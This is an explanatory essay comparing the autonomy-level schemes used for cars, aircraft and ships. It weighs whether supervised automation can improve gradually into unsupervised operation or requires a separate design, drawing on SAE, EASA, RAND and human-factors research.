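# Are levels of autonomy in safety-critical systems a continuous progression or separate designs?

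## What autonomy levels are and what a continuous path would mean

An autonomy level is a numbered category for how a human and a machine divide a task. Engineers, regulators and journalists apply such levels to cars, aircraft, trains, ships and medical devices. The levels usually range from a human doing the whole task to a machine doing it without human help.

Cars are the most familiar example. Ford's BlueCruise, Cadillac's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot steer the car and manage its speed and its distance from the car ahead. They are supervised automation, which means that a human must watch the system throughout and correct it at any moment if something goes wrong. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) puts all three at Level 2. Waymo's robotaxis drive with nobody at the wheel, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) puts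 them at Level 4. They are in unsupervised operation, which means that no human has to watch, or be ready to take over, for the system to stay safe.

Some people think a supervised system that keeps improving will eventually need no supervision. Others think an unsupervised system requires a different design, which improving the supervised one will not produce. A third group doubts that a single scale can describe autonomy at all. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) recounts that in 2012 a Defense Science Board task force told the US Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy. Money and lives depend on the answer. A company that expects gradual improvement to be enough can sell the supervised product today and plan to remove the driver later. If it is wrong, it will have spent years improving a system that will always need supervision.

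### The main scales

One of the earliest scales of automation appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how much of that work a computer might do. The usual practice was to assign each task either to the human or to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a later idea, meant to keep the operator involved. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or it wasn't.

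*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reprints ten levels of autonomy in a wording from 2000. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the human. At level 8 it reports only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

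Neighbouring levels can differ more than they seem to. Suppose a ship's computer plans a turn to avoid another vessel. At level 5, the ship turns only if an officer approves, while at level 6 it turns unless the officer vetoes it. With an alert officer, the ship would behave in much the same way at both levels, but if the officer had fallen asleep, it would turn only at level 6.

The scale has been applied well beyond its undersea origins. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, presents it as a guide to automating industrial work, and an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary placed the decision aids then being introduced for air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5.

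A single number per system soon proved too coarse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. For example, a hospital monitor measures a patient's blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when it drops. This automates most of the first two stages and leaves the other two to a nurse. The model was meant to help designers with function allocation, which means deciding, task by task, what the human does and what the machine does.

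The scale for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the vehicle and aerospace industries, first issued this standard in 2014. It adopted most of an earlier German set of levels and added a sixth. The table below gives the levels. "Fallback" in the fourth column means what happens when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it was designed to handle, and who is responsible for doing it.

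| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (one does the steering, the other the speed) | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
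| 3, conditional | System | System | A human who must be ready | Limited conditions |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human could drive |

Levels 1 and 2 are supervised automation, and Levels 4 and 5 are unsupervised operation. Level 3 fits neither category neatly because the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but has to respond when the system asks. SAE International compares this request to a fire alarm, which people can notice without having monitored it. After asking, the system must keep driving for at least several seconds so that the person has time to take over.

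### Domain, fallback and minimal risk condition

Most of the later argument depends on three terms from the driving standard, and they apply outside cars too.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it to work in, including places, speeds and weather. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. That vehicle leaves its domain when daylight ends, even if nothing in it has broken.

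Fallback is easiest to see at Level 3. For example, a system driving in a motorway traffic jam reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. It signals the person in the driver's seat to intervene, and she takes the wheel and steers around the wreck. The takeover is the moment she resumes driving.

A minimal risk condition is the safe state that a fallback aims to reach if the trip cannot continue. When a Level 4 car in a city centre has a serious fault, it might turn on its hazard lights, reach this state by parking on the shoulder, and call for help. The woman in the traffic jam never needed a minimal risk condition, because she could carry on driving. SAE International defines the condition for cars as a stopped one. An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and stop, so in other sectors the term has to cover any stable, safe state, and reaching it may take much longer.

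SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and a system that can do one may be unable to do the other. For example, a car could drive on a motorway for a year without a mistake but have no safe way to stop if a sensor fails.

### Four meanings of "continuous"

Someone who says that autonomy advances continuously could be making any of four claims.

In the simplest sense, a path can fairly be called continuous if the machine's technical capability improves by small amounts, with no jumps in its record over time. It makes fewer errors per thousand kilometres and handles more kinds of road and weather.

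As a system improves, the human's workload can shrink smoothly while the human's duty stays the same. For example, a Level 3 motorway system may sometimes be able to reach a safe stop by itself, such as when there is an empty shoulder beside the lane. The driving standard allows this and keeps the system at Level 3 as long as it must call on the driver in some cases. If engineers improve the system until it handles nine failures in ten alone, then 99 in 100, then 999 in 1,000 (invented figures), the driver has less and less to do. But she must stay awake and in her seat at every stage, because she cannot know in advance which failure will require her. That duty remains until the manufacturer is prepared to do without her. Anyone who claims that the human's role is shrinking therefore needs to specify whether they mean workload or duty.

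The human role can also change in kind. Automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as Parasuraman and colleagues put it. At Level 4, a person in a distant office may still help a car stuck at roadworks by giving it a new path to follow, a job that did not exist at Level 2. The car does all the driving, and no one has to watch it from second to second to keep it safe.

Engineering requirements are a third thing that might or might not change smoothly. The driving standard gives examples of faults at several levels. When a Level 1 steering feature loses its camera, it can warn the driver and switch itself off, because she is already driving. A Level 3 system that loses a radar sensor has to slow down and keep going for several seconds. A Level 4 system that loses a computing module needs another module to bring the car to a safe stop. This can be read as a smooth series,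 in which the machine must manage alone for no time, then for a few seconds, then for as long as it takes, or as a threshold beyond which a spare computer is required, and the two readings lead to very different budgets.

The fourth claim is that unsupervised systems historically developed out of supervised ones. Shared parts aren't enough to show this. SAE International notes that one set of hardware and software can deliver Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking in the same car at different times. The level assigned to a system doesn't settle the question either, because it is based on what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do. A prototype robotaxi therefore counts as Level 4 from its first day on the road, even while a test driver supervises it. If supervised testing counts, robotaxis did develop out of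 supervised systems. Whether any maker has improved a Level 2 product until it became a robotaxi is a harder question.

Airport shuttles show how far the four answers can diverge. Driverless people movers on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. They follow a fixed course behind physical barriers that keep out people, other vehicles and much of the weather. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs far more technical capability, as SAE International points out, but it still needs a human ready to take over. The less capable vehicle is therefore the one that runs without a driver. The shuttle's designers met the engineering requirements partly by enclosing the track rather than improving the vehicle. Shuttles were also running long before anyone could buy a car that steered itself under supervision, so they cannot have developed from such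 cars, though they may owe something to supervised trains.

A defender of the continuous path can reply that comparing a Level 4 system on a closed track with a Level 3 system on a motorway in the rain changes the domain as well as the level, and the closed track is bound to be easier. Within a single domain the levels are still ordered by difficulty, because a Level 4 system for that motorway has to do everything the Level 3 system does and also perform every fallback. This reply seems right, but it orders the levels only within one domain at a time. It also leaves open whether going from most fallbacks to all of them takes more of the same work or a different kind of work.

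### What a numbered list can prove

Numbers make all of this look more settled than it is, because they can mean different things. On a nominal scale, numbers are only names, so a number 40 bus is not more of anything than a number 12. On an ordinal scale, they also give an order but not the size of the gaps, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, the gaps are also equal, so a rise from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 25.

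The driving levels are not an interval scale. Going from Level 1 to Level 2 gives the system both steering and speed. The step to Level 3 adds watching the road, and the step to Level 4 adds the fallback. From Level 4 to Level 5, the division of labour stays the same and only the domain grows. These steps have no common unit, so it makes no sense to call a Level 4 car "80 percent autonomous". The number of steps also depends on who draws the scale. Gawron describes a scheme with five levels alongside the one with ten, and mentions aircraft operators who recognise just three: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving it on with the flight management computer for hours. She also cites a continuum with two dimensions, how much the computer monitors and how much it controls.

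SAE International calls the driving levels nominal rather than ordinal, but Kim and colleagues observe that people still use them as a ranking. That use is partly justified, because each row of the table assigns the system everything in the row above plus something more. The levels rank the share of the task that the machine performs, but not how hard it was to build, as the airport shuttle shows, or how safe it is.

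Even a sound ranking would not establish a continuous path, because ordered levels can describe either a continuous quantity or separate things. Forecasters sort hurricanes into five categories by wind speed, which varies continuously. The floors of a building are also numbered in order and evenly spaced, but there is no floor between the second and third. One has to examine what the levels describe to tell which kind they are.

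The sharp boundaries between levels are equally weak evidence for separate designs. SAE International's ban on fractional levels such as 2.5 is a rule about labels, meant to leave no doubt about who is responsible for which part of the driving. Some manufacturers already advertise "Level 2+" for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but Kim and colleagues point out that these are still Level 2. That label would apply whether a system needed only one more software update to operate without a driver or could never do so.

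## The case for a continuous path

The oldest argument for a continuous path describes automation as a matter of degree. Gawron writes that an aircraft "does not simply have automation or not", and cites a continuum of monitoring and controlling that Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, described in 1987. Both dimensions run from manual to automatic. A pilot who flies by hand and watches every dial is at the manual end of both. If she engages the autopilot and keeps watching it, controlling moves towards the automatic end while monitoring stays where it was. An alarm that warns of rising ground makes monitoring slightly more automatic and doesn't change controlling.

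Wiener associated fully manual control with high workload and fatigue for the crew, and full automation with boredom, complacency and loss of skill. Someone who believes in a continuous path can read this as a trade that designers make by degrees, accepting a little more boredom for a little less fatigue. Supervised automation is then the point on the path where the computer controls and the human monitors, and unsupervised operation is the point where the computer does both. Engineers can move from the first to the second by automating the monitoring one alarm at a time.

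### Putting a number on it

Wiener's continuum has no units, so nobody can use it to measure how far along a particular system is. Braun, Flad and Hohmann, control engineers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tried to supply units in *A Continuous and Quantitative Metric for the Levels of Automation*. They objected that the SAE levels have no sensible place for shared control, in which a driver and a computer act on the same steering wheel or pedal at the same time.

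Braun and colleagues wanted a scale that runs from manual control to full automation, puts systems in the right order, covers every point in between and gives each system a number by a fixed method. None of the fourteen earlier schemes they reviewed did all of this. Parasuraman and colleagues, for example, treated automation as continuous but gave no procedure for assigning a value. Braun and colleagues also point out that a continuous scale can be divided into levels later, but the continuous values can't be recovered from the levels. They quote the researcher Christopher Miller's warning that "any [discrete] levels structure will omit detail that might be critical".

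Their measure starts from what the human can still make the machine do. At any moment a driver could make her car speed up or slow down at various rates, and each rate would cost her some effort. Every option gets a score of e^(−effort), which is 1 if the option is effortless, close to 0 if it is hard and exactly 0 if the automation has made it impossible. The next step is to calculate how widely the available options spread out. For each option, one squares its distance from the easiest option nearby and multiplies by the score, then adds up the results. If M is the spread in manual driving and A is the spread with the automation switched on, the level of automation is

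α = 1 − A/M

α is 0 when the automation changes nothing, because A then equals M, and 1 when the automation leaves the driver a single option, because there is then no spread.

Suppose that changing speed at a rate of *a* takes *a* units of effort in either direction, so that coasting is easiest, and ignore the limits of the engine and brakes. The spread in manual driving is the integral of a²e^(−|a|) over all rates, which is 4, with 2 coming from braking and 2 from accelerating. Now suppose the accelerator pedal pushes back, so that speeding up takes twice the effort. The accelerating part shrinks by a factor of two cubed, from 2 to 0.25. The total is then 2.25, and α = 1 − 2.25/4, or about 0.44. If speeding up takes three times the effort, α is about 0.48, and if the pedal blocks acceleration altogether, α is 0.5. Engineers can vary the pedal's stiffness continuously, so α can take any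 value from 0 to 0.5. Stiffening the brake pedal in the same way would cover the values from 0.5 to 1, though the car would be unsafe.

Braun and colleagues ran a more realistic simulation, in which a car approaches a stationary one from 150 metres away. Their system A starts pushing back on the accelerator at 100 metres, brakes gently at 50 and forces a stop from 30 metres, whatever the driver does. System B pushes back twice as hard, and system C pushes as hard as B but starts at 130 metres. Their average scores over the approach were 0.558, 0.573 and 0.637. A coarse scale would give all three the same label, but this measure ranks them in the order one would expect. For a vehicle that moves in several ways, one calculates α for each kind of movement and takes the average.

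A continuous description of control is possible, but it is less clear that it helps with the choice between supervised and unsupervised products, because α depends only on the options the human has at a given moment. In the last 30 metres, system A scores 1, the same as a robotaxi with no pedals, yet its driver has to watch the road for the rest of the trip. Braun and colleagues deliberately limited the measure to actions. They left out how people take in information and reach decisions, which they thought researchers did not yet understand well enough to quantify. They also allowed two different systems to have a distance of zero between them, because different automation can produce the same behaviour. That is reasonable for comparing pedals, but it means that two systems with the same α could have entirely different designs, and one of them might have no way to stop safely after a fault.

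### The same parts and the same data

Carmakers argue more concretely that most of the work on cameras, maps and software counts towards both supervised and unsupervised cars, since both have to recognise a cyclist. As the SAE standard notes, one set of hardware can already deliver features at several levels. On this view, each release of a supervised system is a step towards an unsupervised one, and sales fund the development.

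Elon Musk set out Tesla's plan in *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016). Every Tesla would eventually have the hardware to drive itself, but the software would take much longer to refine. In the meantime, customers would use Autopilot under supervision and the company would learn from the whole fleet. Musk expected regulators worldwide to require about 6 billion miles of experience before approving true self-driving. He intended to drop Autopilot's "beta" label once it was roughly ten times safer than the average US vehicle. The plan is a very pure example of the continuous path because it relies on steadily improving the safety of a single product.

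Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance chips and software to many carmakers, offers a range of products that follows the same logic. Its SuperVision system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road. Chauffeur is meant to let them look away, and Drive is meant for vehicles with no driver. The three share a family of chips and much of their software. Chauffeur adds a second system for perceiving the road, which uses radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to back up the cameras. Much of the dispute is about whether to call that addition another step or a different design.

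The wider industry seems to have settled on advanced supervised systems for now. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes carmakers turning away from an all-or-nothing race to the higher levels. They are concentrating instead on "Level 2+" systems, which imitate Level 3 performance, while they build the data, revenue and regulatory groundwork for what comes later. "L2++" is a marketing name for the next step up, supervised systems that can handle city streets as well as motorways. The title of *Why L2++ might be the bridge between hype and reality* (Partridge, 2026) uses the usual metaphor for this idea, a bridge.

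Selling a supervised driving system can give a company revenue and data for developing a driverless one. The revenue can pay its engineers for ten years even while it has no robotaxi. The data may matter more, because serious hazards are rare and a million customers' cars will meet more of them than a few hundred test cars will. The company can record what its customers' cars got wrong, retrain the software, and send the new version to all of them.

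This part of the argument depends on the software being able to learn. In *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, a paper on drones and air taxis, Mishra and Palanisamy (2023) write that a conventional autopilot follows rules written by people, needs constant supervision by a pilot, and has no process of continuous improvement that would let it cope with a changing world. A system that learns, by contrast, "can progressively take over the complete higher-level task", such as flying an air taxi. In their view, only learning systems can follow the continuous path. They also call automation and autonomy "two very different notions", which conflicts with the idea that every automated system is on the way to autonomy.

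Some AI researchers worry that deep neural networks, the layered learning programs behind most of these systems, can only handle cases that fall between examples they have seen. If so, the training data must cover every unusual case that the vehicle will meet. A defender of the continuous path can argue that this is a reason to have as many cars as possible collecting data. More data would help find rare cases, but it is less useful for proving that none are left. Miles driven under supervision are also hard to interpret statistically, because a human may have prevented the crashes that would have exposed the system's faults.

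Shared parts make an unsupervised system cheaper and quicker to build for a company that already has a supervised one, but this doesn't show that the remaining work is of the same kind. A company might reuse nine tenths of its software and find that the last tenth, together with a backup computer and a second set of brakes, took longer than all the earlier work.

### Aviation's staged plan

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, expects machine learning to enter aviation in three steps. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), systems that assist people would come first, from about 2025. A "gradual ramp up" would follow, with systems that work alongside pilots and air traffic controllers by around 2035. These might help an airliner fly with one pilot, or act as a virtual colleague for a controller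 who is keeping aircraft apart. Advanced automation would arrive progressively between 2035 and 2050, first with human supervision and later without it. Full autonomy would probably come after 2050.

The levels that go with this plan depend on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The table combines the sub-levels in EASA's March 2024 concept paper with a Level 0 from its more recent documents.

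| EASA level | What the AI does | Authority left to the human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | No direct user | Sorting sensor data |
| 1A | Improves the information a person sees | Full | Predicting an aircraft's path for a controller |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Carries out actions under direction | Full | Landing automatically while the pilot can still abort |
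| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the human | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human as safeguard | Limited, after an alert | A drone fleet with one remote operator |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | None | No human involved |

At each step up the table, the system takes over a little more of the work. At 1A it presents information, and at 1B it helps with a choice. At 2A it can act, but the pilot can check every decision and stop every action. At 2B it makes some decisions relatively independently and can change who does what during the flight. At 3A the human no longer follows every action and steps in only when safety requires it, usually after an alert, while at 3B there is no human to step in. The human's role at 3A is rather like the driver's at SAE Level 3.

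The requirements also accumulate from level to level. EASA slides list human-AI teaming as a topic for Level 2, human supervision of AI for 3A, and ways to reduce the risks of unsupervised automation for 3B. A company that gets a Level 1 system approved will already have done some of the work required for Level 2.

EASA also has a reason to proceed in stages whether or not the technology is continuous, which is that nobody has much experience certifying machine learning in aircraft. For now, the agency will not accept it in components whose failure could have the most serious consequences, and it intends to revisit that limit as experience accumulates. By approving modest systems first, the regulator learns how to judge more ambitious ones. Even a company that designed an unsupervised aircraft from scratch might have to wait until EASA had gained that experience.

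The agency has kept to the plan so far. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that it expected near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations where the human is remote or absent. Binding rules are further behind. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet responded by September to public comments on the first proposal, which covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. A second proposal will adapt the first to particular parts of aviation. Air traffic control has a similar plan in *A.3. Automation roadmap* by SESAR JU, the European partnership that is modernising air traffic management, which presents levels of automation as future capabilities to be reached gradually.

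EASA's roadmap is weaker evidence for a continuous path than it looks. EASA based its three levels on industry forecasts and relates them to the "staged approach" that most companies were already planning. The levels therefore reflect what companies intend to do and aren't evidence that it will work. EASA calls the 2035 date a prediction, not a formal target. It expects a stepped approach for commercial air transport, where passengers are on board and pilots are already in the cockpit, but notes an exception for drone makers, who are pushing to reach the last step sooner.

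The scheme also has a break between Levels 2B and 3. Through 2B, the human can intervene in every action and remains accountable for the operation, as today. At Level 3, the system receives full authority to make and carry out decisions, and EASA thinks this transfer will need special consideration of who is accountable. The 2024 guidance covers only models that are frozen at approval, and each system gets one fixed level based on the most it can do, so an approved product does not move up a level by itself. EASA contrasts this with ordinary levels of automation, which can change during a flight. An improved version that does more may need a new classification and more evidence. Progress can still happen in small steps, but someone has to approve each one.

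### The cost of waiting

The remaining argument is moral. If a machine is already somewhat safer than a person, each year spent perfecting it before release allows deaths it could have prevented. Musk used this argument in 2016 to defend selling Autopilot, writing that it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" out of fear of bad press or legal liability.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, quantified the argument by modelling US road deaths over several decades. They compared rules for releasing highly automated vehicles, meaning cars that drive themselves for some or all of a trip. One rule allowed the cars onto the road once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, while stricter rules waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Since nobody knew how fast the cars would improve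 or be adopted, Kalra and Groves ran the model under many combinations of assumptions. Early release saved more lives in the short term under nearly all of them. Waiting never saved more lives in the long term, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

Suppose that 40,000 people die on the roads each year and that cars 10 percent safer than human drivers take over a fifth of the driving. That prevents about 800 deaths a year, and the number grows as the cars improve and spread. A stricter rule that keeps these cars off the road until they are safer would prevent none of those early deaths, and the better cars would probably have arrived under a rule that allowed the earlier ones too.

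EASA may be moving in a similar direction. Certification has traditionally focused on what happens when equipment fails, without crediting equipment for the accidents it prevents. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the June draft, the agency now proposes a "net safety benefit". If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, its makers could meet an assurance standard one level lower than otherwise required. This would not apply where a failure could be catastrophic.

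Kalra and Groves's result is persuasive about when to release a car that is already safer than a human driver. It supports the continuous path less strongly, because a company that built a robotaxi from scratch, without ever having sold a supervised product, could use the same model to argue for launching once the robotaxi was 10 percent safer than a human driver.

Critics have a more damaging reply about supervised products. The model takes the safety of the automated car as an input and lets it improve over time, but it has no separate term for a human supervisor who pays less attention as the car gets better. The safety of a supervised car depends on both the automated system and the supervisor. If a system makes 100 dangerous errors in a million kilometres and the driver catches 99 of them, one gets through. If engineers then cut the errors to 20, but the driver has come to trust the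 car and catches only 18, two get through. The supervised car is then twice as dangerous, even though its automated system makes one-fifth as many errors.

Those figures are invented, and a defender of the continuous path can fairly answer that drivers might stay alert enough for the total to keep falling. Companies could also monitor drivers' attention more strictly as the software improves. The defence then depends on how well people supervise a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and improving the machine alone cannot settle that.

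## The case for separate designs

Opponents of the continuous path think that a manufacturer has to decide early whether a human will be there to correct the machine, because much of the design depends on this. Urmson (2015), in *How a driverless car sees the road*, gave the example of a pedestrian who may or may not be about to step into the road. A system that assists a driver can't brake every time this might happen, because nobody would put up with a car that kept stopping for no reason, so it has to carry on and leave the judgement to the driver. A car with no driver can slow down, get a better look and then respond. On this view, engineers who spend ten years on the supervised car will become very good at leaving hard cases to a driver but make little progress towards a car that has to handle those cases itself.

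People who see the levels as separate designs base their case on definitions, the human's duty, what companies ought to sell, or engineering. Only the engineering arguments could show that a supervised product will never improve into an unsupervised one.

### Levels as intentions

SAE International's driving standard seems at first to favour separate designs. It says that the levels are mutually exclusive, and that the numbering doesn't mean one level is better than another, uses more sophisticated technology or should reach the market earlier. A company could therefore sell a Level 4 system without ever having sold one at Level 2 or 3. The standard also bans half-levels, which fits the same view because a system either needs the driver's help sometimes or never does.

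Manufacturers assign levels to their own systems according to what they intend, and nobody measures the levels. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish a system's level. For example, a Level 3 car and a Level 4 car might drive identically for years and differ only when something went wrong and the person in the driver's seat failed to respond.

A safety driver doesn't lower the level of a robotaxi under test, because the engineers plan to remove the driver once they are sure the car works, whereas a Level 2 car is designed to need a driver. The two drivers might do exactly the same job on the same street, but SAE International would still call it incorrect to classify the test car as Level 2. Poor performance doesn't change a level either. A Level 5 system that meets a road it cannot handle stays at Level 5, and someone who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a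 Level 3 car is still classified as the "fallback-ready user".

A rule of this kind can't settle whether one sort of car can develop into another. The law in many countries treats everyone under eighteen as a child and everyone else as an adult, but this doesn't show that people mature suddenly at eighteen. SAE International calls its levels a convention, not a technical specification. It also says its changes to the earlier German levels include distinctions that allow a "step-wise progression through the levels". If the level numbers imply no order of deployment, a company can skip Level 2, but it can also start there and keep improving.

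### Autonomy as present or absent

Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) offer a test that depends less on anyone's intentions. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, they argue that autonomy on maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) is either present or absent. A process is automatic if it can run without human control under specified conditions. It is autonomous only if its makers have designed and verified it to run without human help, so that the operator can stop paying attention.

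One of their examples is a ship's autopilot. On open water, when the operator knows there is nothing to hit for some time, the autopilot is autonomous. Near other vessels, the same autopilot is only automatic, because someone has to keep judging whether it is safe to leave it on. If engineers connect it to a radar that warns the operator early enough of a possible collision, it becomes autonomous again until the alarm sounds.

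Their criterion makes "early enough" precise by comparing two times. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest that an operator might need to understand the situation and take control safely. The minimum deadline, T_DL, is how far ahead the machine can reliably predict that it won't need her. The operator can safely turn to other things only if

T_DL > T_MR

Rødseth and Wennersberg think T_MR is probably under a minute for an officer on or near the bridge, or for an operator ashore who looks after up to six ships. It might be 20 minutes if the crew are asleep and nobody ashore is covering. If two ships head straight for each other at 15 knots each, the gap between them closes by half a nautical mile every minute. With an officer nearby, the machine has to recognise the danger when the ships are half a mile apart, plus the room needed to turn. With the crew asleep, it has to do so at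 ten miles plus that room. They suggest that recognising it that early may be feasible on the open sea, in fair weather, with a good long-range radar.

If the machine can reliably predict 15 minutes ahead, the ship meets the criterion with an officer nearby but fails it with the crew asleep. The crew could sleep if the machine improved to 21 minutes, but not if it improved only to 19. A gradual improvement in the machine can therefore change a human's duty abruptly. This is better evidence of a real boundary than the SAE rule, because the boundary has a physical cause, which is the time a sleeping officer needs to get to the bridge and understand the situation.

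The boundary is much weaker evidence that the machines on either side of it are different designs, because both times vary continuously. Fog shortens T_DL and a better radar lengthens it, while clearer displays on the bridge shorten T_MR. A shipbuilder could get from 15 minutes to 21 by gradual improvement, just as an aircraft accelerates smoothly along a runway although it is always either on the ground or in the air. A single ship might cross the boundary several times in one voyage as the weather and traffic changed. The boundary is also less sharp than the formula suggests, because predictions vary in reliability. A machine might be right 99.9 percent of the time about the next ten minutes and 99 percent of the time about the next twenty (invented figures), and someone has to decide which is good enough.

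This autonomous ship still needs a human it can wake, so it resembles a Level 3 car and isn't in unsupervised operation. Unsupervised operation would require T_DL to be infinite. A longer-range radar can increase T_DL from 10 minutes to 20, but no radar can make it infinite. The ship would have to handle by itself everything it would otherwise have woken someone for, and that looks like a different kind of engineering problem.

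Rødseth and Wennersberg make the clearest argument that autonomy is all or nothing, but they want to keep a human available and doubt that anyone should attempt full autonomy. They expect the law to keep requiring a captain somewhere, and they think owners are unlikely to leave such expensive ships entirely unattended. If an operator is on duty ashore anyway, it is usually cheaper to let her handle the complicated situations.

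### The cliff edge

Young and Stanton (2023), who study human factors (how people work with machines), object to that arrangement in *To automate or not to automate*. They think the worst systems are those that do most of a complex task and keep a human on hand for the rest. People come to rely on a machine that almost never fails, and are then unprepared when it does. Their "cliff-edge" principle is that designers should hold automation back until it can take over the whole task with perfect reliability. The human's involvement would then stay high for years and drop to nothing without passing through the levels in between.

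Advocates of separate designs still accept automation of small sub-tasks that need little conscious thought or that no human could do. For example, they accept a car's stability control because it works in the background without interfering with the driver's task. They also accept a washing machine because nobody has to supervise it.

The principle goes back to Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989; journal version 1990). Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued that automation had reached an "intermediate level of intelligence". It could take over people's work but couldn't handle every abnormality. He thought designers should make it either less or more intelligent. He cited a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated without alerting anyone until it no longer could, and the aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the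 crew recovered it.

Young and Stanton conclude from this that designers should improve automation or remove it. Norman blamed a narrower problem, which was that the crew lacked feedback and the automation was "not powerful enough" to provide it. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to a first officer instead of an autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned that he had to keep correcting more and more, and the captain would have looked for the cause. Norman would have accepted a supervised system that kept its operators properly informed, although he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build one for the general case.

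Norman's later work doesn't fit the idea of a cliff edge any better. In his 2014 talk *The Human Side of Automation*, he called the partial stages dangerous but proposed getting through them by having the driver and car collaborate. The driver would keep deciding where to turn and how fast to go, and the car would do the precise steering and braking. Norman has also written that nearly full automation is more dangerous than either full or partial automation. If he is right, the danger is concentrated just short of full automation, and a carmaker could safely sell modest automation as long as it went no further.

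The obvious objection to the cliff edge is that people will die while everyone waits. Young and Stanton cite the RAND model in which early release saved hundreds of thousands of lives, and concede that the argument has some statistical merit. Norman himself made a version of it in *Automatic Cars Or Distracted Drivers*. He had long advised going slowly with automation in cars, but changed his mind because drivers had so many new devices to distract them. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 90 feet in one second of inattention. He concluded that imperfect automation was already preferable to distracted drivers. Partial automation may therefore be better than a driver who is reading a text message, even if it is worse than an attentive one.

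Young and Stanton reply that society can have many of the benefits without the automation. Engineers could use the same sensors and software to inform the driver instead of replacing her. For example, one argument for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, was that over a quarter of road collisions are rear-end collisions. If drivers are bad at judging how fast they are closing on the car in front, engineers could use the system's radar to give them that information. The driver would still be driving, so there would be no awkward takeover.

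This suggestion is reasonable, but it answers only part of the objection. A warning saves a life only if the driver reacts in time, whereas automatic braking doesn't depend on her reaction. One would have to measure whether better-informed drivers would crash less than drivers supervising a machine, and the paper has no estimate of this.

The demand for perfect reliability is also too strong. Urmson expected self-driving cars to crash occasionally, so requiring perfection would probably keep them off the road forever. Young and Stanton add that the problems disappear only when a machine can do the whole task in all situations. That standard would rule out a robotaxi confined to one city, even though its passengers don't have to supervise anything. The principle works better if it applies within a single operational design domain and requires only that a human on standby would no longer make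 the car safer.

Even then, the advice is about what to sell. Their diagram shows technology that could move up the levels one at a time, and they recommend that designers not use it that way. A company could improve a single system with trained test drivers for fifteen years, release it only at the end, and still follow the advice fully.

### The developers' argument

The people who build robotaxis go further and say that improving driver assistance won't produce a robotaxi. Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, compared the idea to expecting that practicing jumping hard enough would one day let him fly. One of his reasons was that drivers become less reliable as the technology improves. In 2013 Google lent experimental cars to 100 employees and told them to pay attention. One of them was soon digging a laptop and a cable out of his bag to charge his phone while the car was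 traveling at 65 miles per hour.

Urmson's best technical argument was about braking. An automatic braking system can brake when it shouldn't or fail to brake when it should. With a given set of sensors and software, engineers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Drivers won't buy a car that stops at random, so the makers of an assistance system tune it to avoid needless braking. It might then prevent half of the crashes that the driver would otherwise have had, which is a very good result because the driver already prevents most crashes. A car without a driver has to keep both kinds of error low, and tuning can't achieve that with the same equipment. In his view, it needs more sensors.

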